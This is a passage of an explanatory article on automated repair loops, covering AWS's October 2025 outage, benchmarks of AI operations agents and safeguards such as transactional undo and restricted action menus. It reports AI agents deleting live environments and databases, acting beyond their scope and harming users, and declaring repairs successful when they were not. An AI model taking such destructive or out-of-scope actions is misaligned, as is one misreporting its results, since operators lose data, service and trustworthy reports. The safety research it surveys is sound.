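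The slow Enactor had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main domain name in the region, a newer plan was in place, and the Enactor replaced it with its own, much older one. Another Enactor had just finished installing the newest plan and was deleting plans that were long out of date, including the old one that had just gone live. At 11:48 PM, the domain name stopped leading to any address. Lookups returned an empty answer but no error message.

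The Enactors would normally have fixed this themselves by installing the next plan, but a safety feature prevented it. Each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could quickly restore that plan. The system had to install the new plan and save the pointer together, or do neither. Since the clean-up had deleted the plan in use, there was nothing for the pointer to refer to, and every update failed.

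Engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM. According to Kazuya's transcript, many of their recovery tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. Hundreds of alarms went off. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it.

The repair loop had damaged the record it needed in order to work. The engineers could fix the failure only because they could change the records without going through the Enactor. This wasn't a metastable failure in the sense used by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, because no circle of components kept it going and reducing the load would not have helped.

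### The server manager that collapsed

DynamoDB's recovery at 2:25 AM started the next problem. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to keep track of the physical servers that host them. DWFM holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes by checking the server's state. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

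When the database returned, DWFM began to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and DWFM queued new ones. It soon stopped making any progress, which AWS called "congestive collapse". As in the retry storm, the original fault had gone, but the system was using its capacity on attempts that failed.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting some of DWFM's machines. The restarts emptied the queues, clearing the backlog that had kept the failure going, and by 5:28 AM DWFM had leases on all the servers. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) gives metastability as an important reason why turning a system off and on again works so well.

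The delays then moved to another program, Network Manager, which sends new virtual machines the settings they need to communicate. From 6:21 AM, a large backlog delayed these updates, so new machines started without a working network connection. Engineers reduced the program's load, and updates returned to normal speed by 10:36 AM. At 11:23 AM, engineers began lifting the limits on new machines. EC2 was fully back at 1:50 PM, after 14 hours of disruption caused by a database outage of less than three hours.

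AWS had seen a similar collapse ten years earlier, inside DynamoDB itself. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, the database's storage servers regularly queried a central service for lists of the data they were responsible for. The lists had grown as customers adopted a new feature, and the service was taking almost as long to send them as the servers' time limit allowed. On 20 September 2015, a brief network fault caused many servers to request their lists at once. Servers that didn't receive them in time stopped accepting customers' requests and tried again. These retries slowed responses to healthy servers until they also timed out and stopped accepting requests. Within 18 minutes, more than half of customers' requests were failing.

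Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to process their commands. They made progress only after they paused the storage servers' requests at 5:06 AM. AWS later increased the service's capacity, had the storage servers send requests less often, and allowed more time for each request. In the simple model of a retry storm, each of these changes would raise the tipping point. But the changes protected only that service, and the same pattern appeared in a different one in 2025.

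### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Network Manager's delays also caused false failures in the health checks of AWS's Network Load Balancer. From 5:30 AM, AWS was bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some failed a health check even though the machines they served were healthy, then passed the next one. As a result, the system repeatedly removed machines from DNS and put them back.

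This extra activity overloaded the health-check system, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic out of an availability zone, one of the separate groups of data centres in a region. That took more working capacity out of service, and applications without enough capacity elsewhere had connection errors. AWS's monitoring had detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

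Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand, lost capacity for longer. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks caused automation to shut down some of the machines Lambda needs, while EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones. This was the gaming platform's mistake on a larger scale, since machines could be removed much faster than they could be replaced. Engineers held back less urgent work so the remaining machines could serve the requests customers were waiting for. Lambda had enough machines again by 11:27 AM.

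### Database hosts stuck in replacement

Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, has its own repair loop, which replaces a machine if its login credentials expire and nothing renews them. During the outage some credentials expired, and Redshift began replacing the machines that held them. EC2 couldn't supply new machines, so the replacements didn't finish. Redshift marks the whole cluster as "modifying" during a replacement, and in this case the affected clusters couldn't answer queries.

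Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 AM. New machines began launching at 2:46 PM, and AWS restored the last of the affected clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB had recovered. Unlike the lease renewals, this repair was more blocked than runaway. Redshift could have avoided part of the damage by confirming that a new machine was available before taking the cluster out of use, although the expired credentials might still have caused problems.

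### What AWS switched off and slowed down

In each case, people ended the problem by slowing, stopping or bypassing an automatic process. AWS also switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation in every region, because the same timing fault could have occurred in any of them. According to Kazuya's transcript, the shutdown was complete at 5:38 AM on 20 October, and the automation was running again in all regions by 28 October. Meanwhile, DynamoDB kept running with its existing addresses. AWS couldn't easily add capacity, but it normally plans capacity increases weeks or months ahead. Howard recommended building systems that can freeze this way, so a fault in the automation leaves the system unchanged.

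Leaving a repair loop off works for a list of addresses that stays correct for days. It would work less well for DWFM, whose leases expire within minutes, or for a watcher that replaces machines as they break. Operators should therefore find out before an outage how long each loop can safely stay off.

AWS announced several changes after the outage:

- **Load balancers:** a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.
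- **EC2's data-propagation systems:** a limit on incoming work that depends on the length of the queue.
- **DWFM:** tests of its recovery process at large scale.
- **DynamoDB's DNS:** a fix for the timing fault and further protection against installing a wrong plan.

The limit on load balancers resembles the fleet-wide caps in Autopilot and Cluster API, and has the same drawback when many machines have really failed. A limit based on queue length could save a lot of time because it responds to the backlog before anyone has worked out the cause. In October, DWFM had been in trouble for almost two hours before engineers limited its work.

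The DNS fault was harder to guard against. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct, but the software had drifted from it in small details over the years. They used Amazon Q, an AI assistant from AWS, to compare the model with the code and to search the logs. It found differences that had contributed to the fault, along with others that were only simplifications in the model. The first failure it identified in the logs occurred more than a minute after the outage had begun. Howard said this failure was an effect of the fault, not its cause, although it helped the engineers find the right place to look. An agent with authority to repair whatever it found first could have fixed the wrong thing.

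The long-term record still favours the automation. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who puts availability at 99.84 per cent over the previous year and 99.95 per cent over five years. The one-year figure amounts to about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this one outage.

Howard also questioned how fast the automation needed to run. Most new DNS plans were for routine changes in capacity or traffic that could have taken hours. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor would not have fallen so far behind, and the fault would have stayed hidden. AWS has considered a slow route for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies, such as moving traffic away from a failing zone. But an emergency route that engineers rarely use may not work when they need it. Using a single route for all changes tests it every day, but it also means making routine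 changes at emergency speed.

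## How well AI agents repair live systems

Companies sell operations agents to handle failures that nobody has a procedure for, such as the collapse of AWS's server manager in October 2025. A scripted repair loop responds only to conditions that someone described in advance. Birol Yildiz, whose company iLert sells such an agent, argues in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) that new incidents are too unpredictable for rule-based runbooks, which are fixed lists of steps for responding to a particular alarm.

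*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with a runbook of this kind. The runbook responds to each alarm by restoring a service's previous version, running two copies of the service, or restarting it. Any alarm that isn't on the list leads to a restart. One of the faults in the tests is a new price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects everything that costs less than a dollar. A restart would load the same faulty code. Restoring the previous version would remove the fault, but also everything else in the new release. An agent can read the code, correct the check and install the correction.

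This flexibility makes the range of possible actions open-ended. The agents in the same tests had six tools that could change the running system, including one that could install code the agent had written. An agent's choice of action is also hard to predict, and changing the agent can alter its choices in unexpected places. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an operations agent called Bits, built a testing system partly to find out whether improving one kind of investigation had broken another.

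### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can diagnose and repair a fault introduced into a working system with simulated customers within 30 minutes. Its 90 problems range from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which another language model compares with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judging model agreed with a human expert 95 times. When the agent declares its repair finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

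The tests covered three agents. Stratus, which researchers built for operations work, can undo a failed repair and try again. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent tried every problem six times, three of them with "noise", meaning minor disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a few dropped requests. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without noise and then with it.

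| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |

Claude Code had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6 per cent, and Stratus the best repair rate, 78.5 per cent. No agent did both in more than 60.7 per cent of runs.

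Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis rate. Clark and colleagues read the records of the agents' work and found that every agent tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, the program behind an online shop's web pages was missing a setting. Stratus blamed a different program with a low memory limit and raised the limit, which did not help the shop. Claude Code blamed the software that traces requests through the system. Neither agent inspected the faulty program in any run. Claude Code's mistake matters for repair authority because the software it blamed was healthy and was part of the monitoring.

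Agents sometimes considered the correct cause but settled on a wrong one. In one problem, someone had set an invalid database password. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause, then decided that the database's client had run out of memory.

Even after a wrong diagnosis, the agents got the system working in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 89 per cent after a correct one. Some recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others noticed that the failure had persisted and tried something else. Conventional watchdog programs also restart software without knowing what went wrong, but they don't write explanations. When an agent's repair succeeds, a team may believe its false explanation and leave the real fault in place.

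The agents did worst on the least familiar faults, although the main argument for operations agents is that they can deal with unforeseen ones. Thirteen of the 90 problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks left out, such as faulty hardware and metastable failures. Without noise, Claude Code succeeded at both tasks in 60.8 per cent of runs on problems from earlier benchmarks and 28.2 per cent of runs on the new kinds. Codex fell from 57.8 to 15.4 per cent, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7 to 17.9 per cent. There are only 13 new problems, and they are probably harder as well as less familiar, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

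When a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application for handling them badly, and none suggested checking the disk. In one of the metastable problems, a brief shortage of processor time sets off a retry storm because a program waits only 50 milliseconds for each answer and retries up to 30 times. In problems like this, the agents usually found the bad setting but almost never found the limit on computing resources that made the system vulnerable, and none worked out how the two interacted. Some still ended the failure by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the extra traffic. In one run, an agent proposed removing a network delay that didn't exist.

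Models did worse at diagnosis on a later benchmark, *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents and 50 gigabytes of logs and other records. The best models identified the root cause of an incident only 25 per cent of the time and invented an implausible one in up to 40 per cent of incidents. Traversal, which developed the benchmark with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University, sells operations agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough.

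### Sixty faults in an hour

Engineers on call often have to notice faults themselves and deal with several at once. Tian and colleagues put each agent in charge of a running system for 90 minutes and introduce about sixty faults during the first hour, at an increasing rate. The test software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and about six are active at once on average. The agent has to notice them from a stream of alarms. Every two minutes it starts a new session with the full list of alarms and its own notes from earlier sessions, and it has 110 seconds to investigate and act.

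For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for grouping the alarms it triggers into an incident, a third for naming the service and component responsible, and a third for repairing the fault while it is still active. A later step counts only if the agent has completed the earlier ones. The total becomes a score out of 100. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, would halve the score, but no agent made one.

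Tian and colleagues compared ten methods on two online shops and a train-ticketing system. Nine were agents, which they ran on both Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth was their runbook, which uses no AI model. Keep-agent running on Kimi scored highest, with 41.3. Keep-agent groups the alarms using fixed rules and calls the model once per session to diagnose faults and plan repairs. The runbook came second with 33.5, ahead of the other 17 combinations of agent and model.

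Almost all the points came from describing faults. The runbook repaired 2.4 per cent of the faults in time, more than any other method. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three steps, managing one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another. The agent ORBIT changed nothing in the system but still scored about 26, more than most of the others, because ordinary code grouped its alarms before the model did any work. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much repair authority an agent deserves.

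Most of the agents that acted went to the right service but applied the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi, and 44 of them targeted faults that were never fixed. In one run, Claude Code applied the right remedy too late. It correctly identified a service with a faulty new version, but tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the safety rules rejected before it restored the previous version. That left only two minutes before the test software removed the fault, too little for the repair to take effect. Keep-agent made the same repair three minutes after a similar fault appeared, and it worked.

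As faults accumulated, the agents wrote more reports but rarely made more repairs. ReAct's reports rose from about 4 per session to more than 35.

The time limits explain part of the poor result. When Clark and colleagues tested agents on a single fault with no noise, the average repair time ranged from 6 minutes for Codex to 22 minutes for Stratus with Kimi, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. Many of the marathon's faults would have disappeared in that time. Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests in which faults stayed until the end. ReAct repaired half of the faults when there were five and 18 per cent when there were ten, compared with 0.6 per cent in the marathon. The shorter tests differed in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of faults.

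The five-fault result is probably the better guide for the retailer, whose nightly jobs might produce one or two faults. Sixty faults an hour is a stress test that human engineers would presumably struggle with too, though neither benchmark tested human engineers. Both sets of results probably understate what the best agents can do now, because Tian and colleagues deliberately chose inexpensive models and stronger models have appeared since Clark and colleagues ran their tests.

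### Whether acting beat doing nothing

A failed repair can be harmless or make an outage worse. Tian and colleagues measured the effect on users by counting requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. They compared this count with the count from a run with the same faults but no agent. In the table below, 100 means users fared the same as without an agent, and a higher number means they fared worse. "Out of scope", which the researchers call intervention risk, is the share of actions that reached beyond the services the fault could have affected.

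| Method | Harm to users, Kimi K2.5 | Harm to users, GPT-5.6 Luna | Out of scope, Kimi K2.5 | Out of scope, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 86.9 | 100.8 | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| RAG | 150.5 | 93.5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| ORBIT | 92.8 | 98.6 | no actions | no actions |
| OpenSRE | 99.7 | 92.5 | 0% | 15.8% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1 | 84.5 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Codex | 131.7 | 85.6 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1 | 80.7 | 0% | 0% |
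| OpsMem | 124.3 | 77.4 | 20.0% | 0% |
| COCA | 132.3 | 87.6 | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The runbook scored 111.0 for harm, and 2.8 per cent of its actions were out of scope. It made the most repairs and had the second-highest benchmark score, but it left users worse off than no repair would have.

Excluding ORBIT, which never acted, five of the eight agents made things worse for users when they ran on Kimi. Only one did when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and by less than one per cent. The eight agents' average harm was about 115 with Kimi and 88 with Luna. Changing the model turned several agents from harmful to apparently helpful, even though their tools and permissions stayed the same.

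Some of these differences are probably due to chance. ORBIT's figures should both have been 100, but one was 92.8. OpsMem took only five actions with Kimi across three runs, yet harm to users rose by 24 per cent. Either one or two of those actions did a lot of damage, or the results vary widely from run to run. Successful repairs don't easily explain the apparent benefits with Luna, because Claude Code and OpsMem had the lowest harm of all but completed no repairs in time. Restarting a service or adding a copy of it may have reduced harm temporarily without fixing the fault. The results don't establish that acting is better than doing nothing, and with Kimi they suggest that it was often worse.

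Keeping an agent away from unrelated services would not have prevented this harm. RAG, which retrieves logs and then makes a single plan, had the worst harm figure in the table when it used Kimi, although only 1.5 per cent of its actions were out of scope. ReAct went out of scope much more often but had the best harm figure with that model. An agent can harm users while working only on the service it has permission to repair. Limits on where it acts therefore need to be combined with limits on what it does there and some way to tell whether the repair helped.

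### How companies use operations agents

Anthropic's engineers have unlimited use of Claude, but people still lead the response when it goes down. Palcuie, a reliability engineer whose job is to keep Claude running, explained why in the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, calling Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out what the evidence means.

On the previous New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to requests containing exactly 22 images and found that about 200 accounts had been sending them since that evening. It then found about 4,000 similar accounts, most of which had not yet sent anything, and concluded that the cause was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported an ordinary software bug and wouldn't have called the abuse team.

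Claude did much worse on a common kind of failure. Claude's servers store intermediate results in a cache for text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process the text again, and the number of requests on the graph roughly doubles just as the errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. But the extra requests came from the lost cache, which more servers would not have restored.

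Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's instructions fixes this case, but Palcuie says Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in others. A new colleague who relied on Claude's answer would look for the wrong fault. Clark and colleagues observed a similar habit, in which an agent finds one plausible explanation and stops looking for others. An agent that made this mistake and could add servers without asking would keep paying for more of them while the real fault remained.

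Another Anthropic agent is the first to respond when the company's automatic software tests fail. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. One evening, an employee reported that 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, and said the feature could safely be switched off. The employee switched it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the fix had worked.

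This agent usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the engineer on duty reviews and installs. A second agent has more freedom: it releases new features to a small share of traffic, watches for problems and adjusts the share by itself. It works with the permissions of the engineer who created it.

Amazon gives agents a similar role in running Kiro, its AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates Kiro's alarms. When one went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. It narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and left the engineer on call to decide what to do next.

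Reads make up 96.9 per cent of this agent's tool calls, and it has read-only access to AWS accounts. It also drafts code fixes and alarm threshold changes, which a person has to review.

An agent that mostly reads can still be unsafe, because deleting a database counts as one call, just as reading a line of a log does. The agents in the tests by Clark and colleagues also spent most of their time reading, and typically ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. Amazon's agent is safer because its credentials don't let it change the accounts it investigates.

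AWS reports that nine teams in Amazon's advertising business used its operations agent in April and May 2026 and cut investigation time by 58 per cent. The average time to resolve an incident fell by 33 per cent. These are the company's figures for its own product, but the smaller gain in resolution time would be expected if the agent speeds up diagnosis and people still make the repair. The advertising business has begun experimenting with other agents that would use these diagnoses to install fixes autonomously.

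### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

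According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally require. The newspaper reported a second incident, involving the AI assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the December outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which the work ran). It said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said that the outage affected one service in one region and led to no customer inquiries, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected"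 and that Kiro requests authorisation by default, as The Decoder also reports.

In its reply, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, but it disagrees about what was to blame. Permissions matter in both accounts. If Kiro made a bad decision, narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a required second approval would have given someone a chance to stop it. If the engineer's role was misconfigured, the excess permissions were the fault. Amazon has made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a remedy that fits either explanation.

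Excess permissions are more dangerous when the holder's choices are harder to predict. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer may spend years with the power to delete a live service and never consider doing so to fix a small problem. Conventional repair systems such as Autopilot usually keep their most drastic actions for repeated or severe faults, but no comparable restriction seems to have stopped Kiro from choosing a drastic action. Kiro's default of asking first wasn't enough protection either, because users can change which actions it may take without asking.

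Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports a similar accident outside Amazon. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live system, including a database with years of course records. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified which resources were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and admitted that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make the changes from start to finish.

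Amazon gave a similar explanation for one of a series of outages on its shopping website and app in March 2026. It said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error which its systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should have". Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system one wrong action can harm. Nolan also reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

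An agent that runs with a person's permissions gets all of them, including those the person rarely uses. Anthropic's agent for introducing new features has its creator's permissions. If the creator can do more than switch features on and off, the agent's instructions may be the only thing limiting it to that job. A separate account that can change only those features would enforce the limit even if the agent misread its instructions.

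## Undo, tests and limits on each repair

An agent can make an outage worse even on the service it is supposed to fix. Stratus, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, therefore measures the system before and after every repair, and reverses the repair if the system got worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this rule transactional no-regression in *STRATUS*. They prove that, under three assumptions, an agent that follows it can't leave a system worse than it was when the agent detected the fault.

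### The rule and its proof

Stratus has four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses them. Ordinary code, not a language model, controls which agent runs next.

The rule needs a single number for how bad the situation is. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines, a proxy for lost capacity. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. For example, with weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with four alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 6 + 5 = 15.

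Each repair is a transaction, a database term for a group of commands that either all take effect or leave no trace:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs its commands in order.
3. It measures severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than before, the agent commits the transaction, which means the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

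In two of the paper's examples, the agent stops every copy of a service, changes its software and starts three copies again:

| | Severity before | Partway through | After the last command | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound upgrade | 15 | 22 | 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Faulty software | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo | 15 |

Severity rises partway through both repairs, but the rule compares only the first and last measurements. Otherwise, it would forbid many repairs that involve a restart.

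The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No transaction has more than K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20.

The proof uses induction to show that severity never rises above b, its level when Stratus detects the failure, except perhaps during a transaction. This is true at the start. Suppose it is true at some later point. If the next step only reads, severity doesn't change. If the next step is a transaction that commits, severity ends no higher than it began. If the transaction fails, undo restores the state from before it began. Severity is therefore still at most b after the next step, and by the same reasoning after every later step.

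The first assumption ensures that nobody else changes the system between the record and the decision, and the second covers failed transactions. The proof never uses the limit of K commands, which only keeps transactions short and simple.

The formal model's protection doesn't fully extend to customers. In the faulty upgrade, severity reached 30 before the undo, and restoring the old software wouldn't recover the orders lost in the meantime. A weighted sum also lets one kind of improvement offset another kind of harm. With the weights above, a repair that clears all four alerts but breaks a third promise to customers lowers severity from 15 to 14, so the agent would keep it.

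### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues ran Stratus with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two benchmarks. It solved 9 of 13 repair problems on AIOpsLab, against 46.2 per cent for the next-best agent, and 9 of 18 on ITBench, against 9.2 per cent. They then switched off parts of the system:

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 69.2% | 50.0% |
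| Try another without undoing the first | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, a second attempt rarely worked unless the agent first undid the changes from its first attempt. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of the problems Stratus solved there, restarting the failed programs removed the fault, so earlier mistakes didn't matter much. The evidence that undo helps agents repair more faults therefore comes from only 13 problems, all on AIOpsLab. Neither benchmark measured how well undo prevents harm.

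The first plan worked on only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, and Stratus retried at least five times in more than 30 per cent of cases. It took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with less than four for the next-best agent. On a live service, customers would also have felt any effects of each failed attempt until Stratus undid it.

### Where the assumptions fail

To make undo reliable, Stratus rejects any command it can't reverse or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It records each Kubernetes object before changing it, then restores the objects in reverse order if the repair fails. This suits Kubernetes well because once an old desired state is restored, the platform's own repair loops bring the system back to that state.

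Effects outside the platform are harder to reverse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the retailer's agent restarts the invoicing job and 5,000 customers get a second invoice, restoring the job's settings won't recall those invoices. *The Long Game*, a SIGOPS article by a team at the University of Washington, gives the example of an agent that fixes a failure by turning off authentication. Even if the agent turns it back on a minute later, outsiders may already have copied private data. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a coding agent on 25 kinds of risky task and classed the resulting incidents as irreversible for 18 of them, including posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files.

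Undo can also fail when the system it protects fails. The proof assumes that undo works even after a complete crash, but the software that performs it may be down too. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a pointer kept for quick rollback stopped the DNS automation from recovering.

Stratus's assumption of a single writer holds only among its own agents. The lock doesn't stop an engineer, a watcher or another company's operations agent from making changes. Suppose the retailer's agent records that the invoicing job has 4 gigabytes of memory and starts to change the job's settings. Meanwhile, the engineer on duty raises the memory to 8 gigabytes. If the agent's repair fails, undo restores the 4 gigabytes and wipes out the engineer's fix.

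Agents interfere with one another in the same way. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that four agents writing to one shared record silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that left a cluster in a state they could not have produced by working one after the other, in either order. Locking everything while one agent works would prevent this but make the others wait. *Position* (2026) points out that a database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds or minutes over a single step. The other standard method lets all agents proceed and cancels conflicting work, which wastes expensive computation. As a compromise, Bindschaedler locks only the services a repair touches, so repairs to separate services can run at the same time.

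The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption that the system does not change between the agent's actions. A failing system often gets worse by itself. In a retry storm, severity could climb while the diagnosis agent is still reading logs, which would break the guarantee even if Stratus made no mistake. Changing conditions also make it unreliable to compare severity before and after a repair. The agent may keep a useless repair because traffic, and severity with it, fell overnight, or undo a good one because traffic surged. Tian and colleagues could compare their results with runs without an agent, but that isn't possible during a real outage.

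Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 commands by measuring the share of problems Stratus solved, which rose from zero with three steps to about 54 per cent with ten and levelled off after 15. They didn't measure how much damage a longer transaction could do, so we can infer little about risk from the limit. Even a single command can stop every copy of a service, as both upgrade examples show.

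### What severity leaves out

Severity includes only what the monitoring records, so an agent that can edit the alerts could lower severity without repairing anything. A repair attempted in good faith can have the same effect. The Washington team found that their agent sometimes responded to a memory leak by raising the program's memory limit, which clears the alert and passes the commit test but doesn't stop the leak.

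Combining several measurements catches some of these cases. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Because Stratus checks requests as well as components, it kept looking, found the wrong file and replaced it. All 120 requests in the next test succeeded.

The timing of the check matters as well. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials of ten model and software combinations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks. After each agent finished, they kept traffic flowing for three minutes and restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again. The best combination passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Of the 1,948 failures, 782 involved a change that was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger.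 In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. Some failures belong to both groups.

A check made right after the last command could accept a repair that won't last. It could also reject a correct repair that needs time to clear a backlog. The retailer could wait for a full run of the invoicing job before accepting a repair to it, but the team may not know until the next night whether the repair worked.

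### A fixed menu of actions

Undo deals with a bad repair after the agent has made it, while Bindschaedler's system restricts what the agent can attempt. Its agents can't run commands and can only propose actions from a list of seven: restart a service, move traffic away from it, bring the traffic back, cut off a failing dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of copies, or restore an earlier configuration.

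Each action has a type that determines how the system recovers if the action fails. The system can run a restart again. It can exactly reverse adding two copies of a service by removing two. If moving traffic away fails, it needs to take a further action to correct the result. Irreversible actions aren't on the list, and an operator has to authorise them separately.

Only a small program called the microkernel can change the live system. It rejects a plan that conflicts with another repair or reaches beyond the services connected with the fault. It gives the reason so the planning agent can try again, up to three times. A second AI agent, the verifier, then reviews the plan.

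Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made the service more than 10 per cent worse for over 30 seconds. In simulated incidents, agents with unrestricted tools did harm 77 per cent of the time. The menu reduced this to 24 per cent, and adding the verifier reduced it to 4 per cent. In live tests on a small social network, the menu alone reduced the rate from 90 per cent to zero. Those tests covered only 30 incidents, so the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

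Restricting the agent to a menu of repairs makes some repairs impossible. For example, no option on the menu would install corrected code for the price check that rejected everything under a dollar. The limits on scope also depend on accurate records of which services call one another. When the system recorded only half of all requests, it detected just 46 per cent of the connections, so it could treat a widely used service as isolated.

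### Trying the repair on a copy

GuardedAct also uses a menu, but tests each action before allowing it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, have a language model propose several repairs and try each on a simplified copy of the system. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds. GuardedAct estimates the blast radius B by adding up the services that would get worse, weighted by their traffic and by how long the trouble lasts. It then calculates a rollback confidence:

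RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

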